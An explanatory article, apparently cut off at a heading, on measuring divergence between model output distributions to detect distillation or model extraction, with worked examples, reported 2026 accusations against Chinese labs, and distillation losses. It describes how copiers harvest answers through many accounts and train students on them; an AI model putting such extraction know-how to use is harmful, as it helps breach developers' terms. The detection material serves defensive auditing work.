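# Using output-distribution divergence to detect or prevent copying of models through their outputs

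## Copying a model through its outputs

Output-distribution divergence measures how much two AI models differ in the probabilities they assign to the same set of possible answers. A developer can copy a model by training a new one on its answers, which pulls the new model's probabilities towards those of the original. Someone who suspects copying can measure the divergence between the two models and check whether it is smaller than expected for models developed independently. The original model's developer can also change the answers the model gives so that a copy learns less from them.

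The teacher is the model that supplies the answers, and the student is the model that learns from them. A suspect model is one whose origin is disputed.

### Logits, probabilities and temperature

An image classifier takes a picture and gives each possible class a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A language model does the same with text, but its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. At each step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The full set of probabilities for one input is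 the model's output distribution.

Temperature is a number by which the software divides every logit before it applies softmax. For logits z and temperature T, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A higher one flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them, until near zero the top answer takes almost everything. An invented classifier with four classes, looking at a photograph of a dog, might give these figures:

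| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 47.4% |
| Wolf | 4 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 28.7% |
| Cat | 2 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 17.4% |
| Truck | −2 | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 6.4% |

The ranking stays the same at every temperature. What changes is how visible the lower entries are.

Someone who sees only the answer "dog" learns which of the four classes the classifier rated most likely. The probabilities in the T = 1 column also show that it rates a wolf about seven times as likely as a cat, and a cat about 55 times as likely as a truck. The logarithm of the ratio between any two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, divided by T, so someone who has all the probabilities and knows the temperature can recover every logit up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't change the softmax output.

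The probabilities on the wrong answers give a student model extra information to learn from in every reply. They can also help an auditor judge whether one model was copied from another. Two good classifiers built from scratch by separate teams will both answer "dog" because the picture shows a dog, so their agreement is mainly evidence that both work. How each one spreads the remaining 13% depends more on its training data, its design and the random numbers it started from. Some similarity is still likely there, since wolves look like dogs and any competent classifier will probably rank "wolf" second.

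### Distillation and model extraction

Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. In its classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's full probabilities, often computed at a raised temperature to give small probabilities more influence. People now use the word more loosely for language models. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another.

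A student of this second kind may never see the teacher's probabilities, but it still learns about them because each piece of text is sampled from the teacher's distribution. If a teacher answers "wolf" to 12% of repeated requests, a student that learns to predict those answers will move towards giving "wolf" 12% of the time too. If the teacher always returns its top answer, "dog", the student never sees "wolf" and can't learn its probability from those answers.

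Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) called distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and noted that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Model extraction is distillation without the owner's consent, in which someone copies a model by querying it and training on the answers. Companies and officials also call it adversarial distillation or a distillation attack. The training procedure can be identical in both cases. They differ only in whether the owner gave permission, which cannot be determined from the student's probabilities.

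Developers mostly limit this copying by contract. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, observed in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the practice often breaches a developer's terms of use or a model's licence. Toner says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the Chinese firms they had detected were breaching their terms of service, because those firms meant to train competing models.

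Copyright is a weaker tool. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argued that copyright protects works of human authorship, as a US court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and that most copyright offices do not count AI outputs as such works. If nobody holds copyright in the outputs, training on them does not infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Copyright also does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation, and the behaviour that a student model learns seems to fall into these categories. So even perfect proof that a model learned from another model's answers would not settle the legal question, which would depend on what the copier had agreed to and how it got access.

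### What an outsider can see

How well anyone can compare two models depends on what their owners expose. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers, and customers use them through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns an answer.

The most informative interface returns the full output distribution. Small image classifiers sometimes do this, since they may have only ten or a hundred classes. An auditor can then compute the exact divergence on an input by querying each model once, and needs only to choose a good set of probe inputs for comparing the models.

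Some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. An auditor can still compare the tokens that appear on both models' lists and group all the others into a single category. Grouping can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, so the result is a lower bound on the true divergence. Two models may assign similar probabilities to their top five tokens and still differ on the other hundred thousand.

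Many services return only text. For short answers, the auditor can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but this is slow. Estimating a probability of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 requests, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears on average once in a thousand requests. Counting doesn't work for long answers, because hardly any of them repeat word for word. For these, the auditor has to use a coarser measure, such as the frequency of particular words or the output of a separate classifier trained to tell models apart by their writing.

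At the other extreme, a developer publishes a model's weights, so anyone can run it on any input, read every logit and set any temperature. Comparing the weights of two models may also show that one began as a modified version of the other. This comparison is little help in detecting distillation, because a student can have a wholly different design from its teacher and share none of its weights.

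An auditor may have different kinds of access to the teacher and the suspect model, and these mixed cases are often the useful ones. For example, an auditor who has only text from the teacher but can run the suspect model freely can feed it that text and record the probability it gives each token. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities gives one of the two terms in the KL divergence from teacher to suspect, the measure that much of this research uses. The other term requires the teacher's own probabilities, which a developer auditing on its own behalf already has. A practical obstacle is that two language models may divide text into different tokens, in which case their probabilities do not refer to the same list of outcomes.

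A developer that suspects an open-weight rival of copying its model is in a fairly strong position because it has complete access to both models. The copier had less access. It may have seen only sampled text, often without the model's reasoning, which developers now commonly withhold.

### The accusations of 2026

Copying became a public dispute between American and Chinese AI developers in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered activity up to August. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic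 now accused seven China-based labs of copying and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described an effort that July to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July. OpenAI attributed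 a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

These are still allegations, and some of their details are doubtful. The agencies dated one round of DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so using its outputs is different from evading a ban on access to Claude.

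In July, White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its own Kimi K3, and Moonshot's recorded replies date from that month. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, quoted Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business, who denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original work on the model's architecture. The article also reported that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3 on other grounds, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted a Moonshot employee who pointed out that Fable had gone public only two weeks before K3 launched. China also rejected the charge and said its AI sector had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic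 technology* (2026).

The timing argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It works less well against the narrower claim that Moonshot used those answers in a last round of training, because answers can be collected quickly. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

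Anthropic based its attributions on matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what partner companies had seen on their own platforms. Johnson noted that OpenAI's post offered no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. Evidence like Anthropic's can show who sent the questions, but by itself it can't show whether the answers were used to train a particular model or how much they affected it. Comparing outputs can help show that influence, but it can't identify the account holder or establish a breach of contract, so a strong case would include both kinds of evidence.

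### Detecting copies and protecting outputs

Divergence has two uses here, and they require different kinds of proof. One is detecting copying after the fact. An auditor measures the finished suspect model's divergence from the supposed teacher and compares it with the divergence between models known to be unrelated. Without that comparison, a small divergence is not evidence of copying, because models that learn from similar data to do similar work tend to resemble one another.

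Divergence can also be used for prevention, where the developer alters the teacher's outputs so that a student trained on them turns out worse. It measures how far the altered outputs have moved from the originals, which is a rough guide to what customers lose, and how far the student ends up from the teacher. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards of this sort that would not degrade the service for legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended subtle changes to the responses that suspected distillers receive. Limiting the changes to suspects spares everyone else, but it works only if the developer has identified the right accounts. The July traffic that OpenAI described had only four prompts per user, which gives a developer very little evidence about any one account.

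## Measuring how far apart two predicted distributions are

An auditor measures how close a suspect model is to a teacher by reducing their two lists of predicted probabilities to a single number. The usual measures are total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The choice of measure can change which of two suspects appears closer to the teacher, so the auditor needs to know what each one is sensitive to.

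In a hypothetical example, a teacher model and a student model each assign probabilities to the answers dog, wolf and cat for the same photograph. The teacher's distribution is P = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the student's is Q = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Both models rank the answers in the same order, so someone who sees only their top answers will find no difference between them.

### Total variation

Total variation (TV) adds up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities and halves the result:

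TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |P(i) − Q(i)|

The gaps here are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.09, which add up to 0.60, so TV is 0.30. Halving avoids counting the same probability twice, since the 0.30 that "dog" loses under the student goes to "wolf" and "cat". TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possible answer in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of answers (*Product testing with single-copy measurements*, 2025). In the example, that set is "anything but dog", which has a probability of 10% under the teacher and 40% under the student.

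TV also limits how well anyone can tell the models apart from a single answer. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two models, draws an answer from it and asks an auditor which model it was. The best strategy is to guess the teacher if the answer is dog and the student otherwise. That guess is right 90% of the time for the teacher and 40% for the student, or 65% overall, which equals (1 + TV)/2, the highest accuracy any strategy can reach. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) gives the same limit in terms of errors. The rates at which the best test mistakes each model for the other add up to 1 − TV, which here is 10% + 60% = 70%.

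TV's weakness is that it measures only the absolute difference between probabilities. A rise from 50% to 51% has the same effect as a rise from 0.01% to 1.01%, although the second is about a hundredfold increase. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, almost every token has a tiny probability, so TV mostly reflects the few most likely tokens.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

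KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

For each answer, the auditor takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, multiplies it by the first model's probability and adds up the results. Swapping the models changes both the ratio and the multiplier:

| Answer | P | Q | ln(P/Q) | Term in KL(P‖Q) | Term in KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.365 | −0.243 |
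| Wolf | 0.09 | 0.30 | −1.204 | −0.108 | 0.361 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 0.10 | −2.303 | −0.023 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.234 | 0.348 |

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Individual terms can be negative, but their sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

In information theory, the surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability. An answer with a probability of 1 has no surprise, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. KL(P‖Q) is the average extra surprise of someone who expects answers to follow Q when they actually follow P, compared with someone who knows P. Here it is 0.234 nats per answer.

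### Why the direction matters

Distillation researchers call KL(teacher‖student) forward KL and KL(student‖teacher) reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines both for next-token predictions, weighting by the teacher's probabilities in forward KL and by the student's in reverse KL.

Forward KL is therefore high when the student gives little probability to answers that the teacher often gives. Reverse KL is high when the student gives substantial probability to answers that the teacher rarely gives. The example student's worst error is of the second kind, since it gives cat ten times the teacher's probability. Cat has a weight of only 1% in forward KL, where its term is close to zero, but 10% in reverse KL, where it accounts for about two thirds of the total.

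An overconfident student shows the opposite pattern. Let R = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), a student that almost never gives wolf, which the teacher gives 9% of the time. Its forward KL is 0.335 and its reverse KL is 0.096. The hesitant student Q is closer to the teacher by forward KL (0.234 against 0.335), but R is much closer by reverse KL (0.096 against 0.348). An auditor who reports a "KL divergence" needs to give its direction, because the direction can change which student appears closer to the teacher.

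Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the terms with a teacher that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Training with forward KL stretches the student's peak across both of the teacher's, while training with reverse KL fits it closely to one and leaves the other uncovered.

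Forward and reverse KL differ less as the models get closer. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, showed that the two directions give nearly the same training signal when the student's predictions are already near the teacher's. The values also converge. For a student at (0.890, 0.098, 0.012), forward KL is 0.00057 nats and reverse KL is 0.00059. Direction matters most for partial or poor copies, which are also the hardest cases for an auditor.

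### Near-zero probabilities and JS divergence

JS divergence treats both models alike. It compares each with the midpoint between them, M = (P + Q)/2, and averages the two results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, M is (0.75, 0.195, 0.055). KL(P‖M) is 0.077 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.055, so JS is 0.066 nats. In the coin-toss game, JS is the average information that one answer carries about the toss. The toss holds 0.693 nats, so one answer provides just under a tenth of that. For the overconfident student R, JS is 0.032 and TV is 0.098. Both measures, like reverse KL, put R closer to the teacher than Q is.

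The main reason to prefer JS is that it stays bounded as probabilities approach zero, whereas KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to anything that P allows. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced a family of measures without this problem, including JS. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019) gives a short proof that JS cannot exceed log 2. The midpoint M always includes half of P, so the ratio P/M is never above 2 and its logarithm is never above log 2. The same holds for Q. Adding the two directions of KL also gives a symmetric measure (0.582 nats here), but Nielsen points out that this sum has no upper limit.

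To see the effect, lower the teacher's probability for cat step by step, give the difference to wolf and leave the student Q unchanged:

| Teacher's probability for cat | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.348 | 0.066 | 0.30 |
| 0.000001 | 0.255 | 1.238 | 0.076 | 0.30 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.255 | 2.619 | 0.076 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.255 | infinite | 0.076 | 0.30 |

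The softmax function never produces an exact zero, but auditors still encounter zeros because a service may round its probabilities to two decimal places or exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Estimating probabilities by counting replies can also produce zeros. If an auditor asks the teacher the same question 50 times, an answer with a probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of never appearing. A common fix is to replace every zero with a small positive number, called a floor, but the result can depend heavily on the floor chosen. In the table, a floor of one in a million gives a reverse KL of 1.238, while a floor of one in a trillion gives 2.619.

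JS avoids this, but it is almost insensitive to rare answers. The teacher's probability for cat fell by a factor of ten billion between the first row and the third, yet JS rose by only 0.010. If copying shows up mainly in the probabilities a model assigns to unlikely answers, JS can miss much of the evidence.

### Temperature

Raising the temperature gives unlikely answers more weight. An auditor who has a model's full probabilities can apply a new temperature without seeing the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Doing this to both P and Q gives:

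| Temperature | Teacher's probability for cat | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.203 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.234 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.118 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 17.2% | 0.037 | 0.038 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 gives cat 17 times as much weight in forward KL. The total still falls, because a higher temperature also moves both distributions towards equal probabilities and so towards each other. Forward and reverse KL also converge, which fits Zucchet and Linderman's proof that the two become equivalent as the teacher's distribution becomes flat.

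The comparison is meaningful only if both models run at the same temperature. Otherwise, a temperature setting hidden from the auditor can make an exact copy look like a loose imitation. Forward KL between the teacher at a temperature of 1 and an exact copy at 2 is 0.120 nats, slightly more than the 0.118 between the teacher and the hesitant student when both run at 2.

### What sampled text reveals

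When a service returns only text, an auditor can still score the teacher's answers with a suspect model whose probabilities are visible. The average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the suspect gives those answers is called the cross-entropy. To see how it relates to KL divergence, split the logarithm into two parts:

−log Q(y) = −log P(y) + log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Averaging both sides over answers y drawn from the teacher P gives

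E[−log Q(y)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The first term on the right, H(P), is the teacher's entropy, the average negative log-probability it assigns to its own answers. The second is forward KL. In the example, these are 0.3576 and 0.2335 nats, so the hesitant student's average score on the teacher's answers is their sum, 0.5911 nats.

An auditor who has only the teacher's text can calculate the hesitant student's score of 0.5911, but not how much of it is the teacher's entropy. This matters because any competent model scores low on predictable text, whether or not it is related to the teacher. The score is still an upper limit on forward KL, because entropy is never negative. The auditor can also compare suspects, since the teacher's entropy is the same for all of them. The overconfident student R scores 0.6926 on the same answers, so the auditor can tell that its forward KL is about 0.10 nats higher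 than the hesitant student's without knowing either value. Tests for identifying a language model's teacher use such differences.

For the hesitant student, about 700 teacher answers are enough to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.01 nats.

The identity also explains why a student can copy a teacher by training on its text. As *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, the entropy term depends only on the teacher, so training can ignore it. Anything that lowers the student's cross-entropy on the teacher's text lowers forward KL by the same amount.

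Reverse KL cannot be measured with this kind of access because it requires the teacher's probabilities for answers that the student produces, and the teacher's text does not contain them. Also, the P in the identity is the distribution that produced the text. If the service samples at a low temperature, or skews its sampling to hinder copiers, both terms describe the altered distribution.

### From single answers to whole texts

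The number of possible texts is far too large to list, but KL divergence breaks down into one step per token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum over tokens. Zucchet and Linderman use this to show that

KL(P‖Q) over whole texts = E[ Σ_t KL(P_t‖Q_t) ]

where P_t and Q_t are the two models' distributions for token t, and the average runs over texts written by P. An auditor can therefore take texts from the first model, compute the divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position and add up the results.

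Computing forward KL over whole texts requires texts from the teacher, and computing reverse KL requires texts from the student. An auditor can also compute reverse KL token by token on the teacher's texts, and researchers sometimes train models this way. But the total is not the reverse KL between the models' distributions over whole texts, because it leaves out how the models differ on passages that the student generates and the teacher would be unlikely to produce.

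The summed divergence grows with the length of the text. If a teacher and a student differ by an average of 0.234 nats per token, they differ by 23.4 nats over 100 tokens. A typical teacher text of that length is more than ten billion times as probable under the teacher as under the student. Auditors usually divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare long and short answers.

This growth makes it easy to tell two known models apart. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* includes an inequality that limits TV for a given KL divergence:

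TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

KL divergences add across independent answers, as they do across tokens. For the teacher and the hesitant student, the inequality implies that a test needs at least ten answers for its two error rates to total 5% or less. The number needed in practice is also small.

Showing that two models differ is of little use to an auditor, because no student matches its teacher perfectly. Given enough text, a statistical test will distinguish a teacher even from a student trained directly on its outputs.

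### Averaging over inputs

Each value so far describes a single photograph or prompt. To compare models as a whole, an auditor averages the divergence over a chosen set of probe inputs. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) averaged KL divergence this way to infer facts about a classifier's training data, such as the share of women in it. They used the same inputs for every pair of models and noted that JS or TV could replace KL.

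The average divergence depends as much on the inputs as on the models. Two classifiers might have a KL divergence of 0.001 nats on easy photographs and 0.234 on ambiguous ones. Their average is then 0.013 if 5% of the photographs in the probe set are ambiguous, but 0.118 if 50% are, about nine times as high for the same two models. A reported divergence of "only 0.01" therefore means little without a description of the probe set.

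Competent models all look like copies on easy inputs, because they put nearly all their probability on the correct answer. Meaningless inputs may make a real copy look independent, because even a copy can behave erratically where it had no training examples. The best inputs are those on which copies and independent models score differently. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a copyright test for classifiers that averages JS over inputs generated with that aim.

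An average also doesn't show how the differences are spread across inputs. A mean of 0.05 nats might come from small differences on every input or from one very large difference among a hundred. The mean KL becomes infinite if, on even one input, the second distribution assigns zero probability to an output that has nonzero probability under the first. An auditor can limit these problems by also reporting the median, or by using JS, which is at most 0.693 nats on any input.

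### Missing probabilities and mismatched tokens

An auditor may use only the few highest probabilities at each position, even when a service reveals all of them, because calculating a divergence over the full vocabulary at every token takes a lot of compute for large models (*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, 2026).

Grouping the missing answers, or tail, into one category creates what Zucchet and Linderman call a tail bucket. They also describe an alternative, which drops the tail and rescales the visible probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a tail bucket, the loss has an exact formula:

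KL(P‖Q) = KL(grouped) + P(tail) × KL(P_tail‖Q_tail)

Here KL(grouped) is the divergence after grouping, P(tail) is the total probability that P gives to the missing answers, and P_tail and Q_tail are the two distributions within the tail. If the auditor sees only the probabilities for dog, the grouped forward KL is 0.2263 nats. Adding the hidden part, 0.10 × 0.072 = 0.0072, gives the full 0.2335. The hidden part is small because the teacher gives the tail only 10%. Reverse KL weights the hidden part by the student's 40% instead, so grouping lowers the value more, from 0.348 to 0.311.

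Rescaling is riskier because the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true divergence. Suppose a student gives dog 0.50 and wolf 0.05, and spreads the other 0.45 over many answers that the auditor cannot see. The ratio of dog to wolf is ten to one, as it is for the teacher, so the two models look identical after rescaling. With a tail bucket, the forward KL would be 0.544 nats. Rescaling can also overstate the divergence. If two models have the same tail, which holds half of the probability, and differ only in how they divide the other half between two visible answers, rescaling doubles the measured divergence.

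The comparison is also harder when the two models list different top tokens. If a token is on the teacher's list but not the suspect's, the auditor knows only that the suspect's probability for it is no higher than the lowest probability on the suspect's list. The token's actual probability could be slightly lower than that or practically zero, and forward KL is very different in those two cases.

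A more basic problem arises when the two models have different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. One model may have a single token for "wolfhound", while another splits it into "wolf" and "hound". Suppose both models assign a probability of 10% to the next word being "wolf" and 5% to it being "wolfhound". The first model gives the token "wolf" 10%, but the second gives it 15%, because that token can begin either word. Comparing the token probabilities directly would show a difference, even though both models assign the same probabilities to the words.

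Models with different tokenizers can be compared on whole texts, since both can assign a probability to the same string of characters. The auditor adds up the log-probabilities of each model's own tokens and compares the totals. Dividing each total by the number of tokens would make the result depend on the tokenizer again. For example, suppose two models both give a 100-character passage a total negative log-probability of 40 nats, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. Their scores per token are 2.0 and 1.6 nats, while both score 0.4 nats per character.

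Counting only the standard split of a string into tokens slightly underestimates the string's probability, because a model can usually produce the same string through several splits, and the true probability is the sum over all of them. Mismatched tokenizers also leave the auditor with just one number for the whole passage, instead of a full list of alternatives to compare at each token, so a reliable estimate takes more text. If the auditor can choose the questions, it is simpler to ask for answers that are a single token in both vocabularies, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters of a multiple-choice test. All the measures then apply directly, but only to the narrow range of behaviour that such questions can test.

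## Divergence as the copier's training objective

A copier trains a student model by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. In distillation, the loss is usually the student's divergence from the teacher, or a quantity that falls as that divergence falls, so training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. The choice of loss affects which features of the teacher's distribution the student picks up, and therefore what an auditor can later find.

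### The standard distillation loss

The usual loss for classifiers comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It adds a term for matching the teacher to a term for getting the right answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, write it in this form:

L = α T² KL(P⁽ᵀ⁾‖Q⁽ᵀ⁾) + (1 − α) CE(y, Q)

P⁽ᵀ⁾ and Q⁽ᵀ⁾ are the teacher's and student's output distributions at temperature T, and Q is the student's distribution at temperature 1. CE(y, Q) is the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the true label y.

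The weight α runs from 0, where the student ignores the teacher, to 1, where it ignores the labels. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. At a temperature of 1, using the two terms is equivalent to training on a single target, αP + (1 − α)y. The teacher in the previous section gives dog, wolf and cat probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for a photograph of a dog. If α is 0.9, a student that minimises the loss perfectly outputs (0.91, 0.081, 0.009), a forward KL of 0.0006 nats from the teacher. If α is 0.5, it outputs (0.95, 0.045, 0.005), which is 0.021 nats away. The weight therefore affects how easily an auditor can detect the copy. In both cases, the student still rates wolf nine times as likely as cat, as the teacher does.

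The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance when the copier changes the temperature. Training changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises with that logit. For the KL term without its multipliers, the gradient for answer i is

(q_i − p_i) / T

where q_i and p_i are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature T. Raising T shrinks the gradient twice, once through the division and again because flatter distributions lie closer together. The table gives the gradients for the hesitant student (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). A negative value means that training raises the logit.

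| Answer | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 4, multiplied by T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.300 | −0.032 | −0.507 |
| Wolf | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.164 |
| Cat | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.342 |

Without the factor, the teacher's influence at T = 4 would be about a tenth of what it was, and the labels would dominate. The factor returns the gradients to a similar overall size, but the correction for cat, the answer the student overrates most in relative terms, is now almost four times as strong.

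At very high temperatures, the gradient approaches (z_i − v_i)/(NT²), where z and v are the student's and teacher's logits, each shifted to average zero, and N is the number of classes. Multiplying it by T² removes the dependence on temperature, and the student in effect learns to reduce the squared differences between the logits. *REDistill* (2026) derives the same scaling for another divergence. Matching every logit does not always give the best accuracy, because the teacher's training hardly constrains its most negative logits, which may be mostly noise. For a very small student, Hinton and colleagues found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones.

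Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much the small probabilities can convey. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. The researchers also tried removing every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It must have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

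### Training on sampled text

As the previous section showed, a copier who receives only text can still reduce forward KL. The individual training steps show how. Fine-tuning treats each sampled answer as if it were the true label, so the hesitant student's gradients depend on which answer the teacher happened to give:

| Teacher's answer | How often | Gradient for dog | Gradient for wolf | Gradient for cat |
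|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90% | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Wolf | 9% | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 1% | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Weighted average | | −0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The averages equal the gradients for T = 1 in the earlier table. A copier who sees only the teacher's replies therefore makes the same updates, on average, as one who sees every probability. Its updates are noisier, though, because the teacher answers "cat" in only about one in a hundred replies, while the full distribution shows that 1% every time.

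The equivalence holds only if the replies come from the teacher's unaltered distribution. If the copier keeps only the replies that a checker marks as correct, the target for this photograph becomes (1, 0, 0), and the teacher's 9% for wolf disappears from the training data. If the copier collects only one reply per prompt, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the student gives that reply a probability of 1, so the student can learn how the teacher spreads its probability only by generalising across many similar prompts.

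### Training on the student's own text

A student that learns from the teacher's text practises only on passages that the teacher would write. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses reverse KL as the loss. The score for each token is

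log P(token) − log Q(token)

which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Averaged over tokens drawn from the student, the score is the negative of reverse KL, so raising it lowers the divergence.

A service that returns only text doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, so this method mainly suits developers who distil their own models or use an open-weight teacher. Someone copying a closed model from its text is largely limited to forward KL.

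*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) treats the source of the text and the direction of KL as separate choices, since either direction can be used on text that the student wrote. Some comparisons change both at once, including one in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026). There, the teacher had access to a record of earlier attempts at a task, and the student had to learn to do the task without it. Forward KL on the teacher's text kept 96.7% and 98.4% of the record's benefit on two tasks, while reverse KL on the student's text kept 9.1% and 0.4%. The proposed explanation is that the student rarely made the good decisions by itself, so the teacher had few chances to reinforce them. If so, the source of the text is at least partly responsible for the gap, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the direction of KL.

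*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL, changing nothing else. On news facts the model did not already know, forward KL reached 38% accuracy and reverse KL 11%. The gap was smaller on software tool use, which the model could already partly manage (66.3% against 55.7%).

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* also compared forward and reverse KL, using maths problems and text written by the student. Reverse KL had the higher average accuracy on three of four tests, but only by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. On the two smallest tests, each direction scored higher on one, by two or three answers out of 240. Together, these results suggest that forward KL is better at teaching a student something new, while the direction matters much less for skills the student already has.

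The direction of the divergence also affects how uncertain the copy is. After reverse-KL training, a student was highly uncertain (an entropy of at least 1) at only 6.8% of the tokens it generated, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. This resembles the overconfident student in the previous section, which was further from the teacher by forward KL than by reverse KL. Adding forward KL to the training objective where the teacher was uncertain kept the student's uncertainty closer to the teacher's and, for the largest student, raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by about five percentage points.

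### Alternatives to KL

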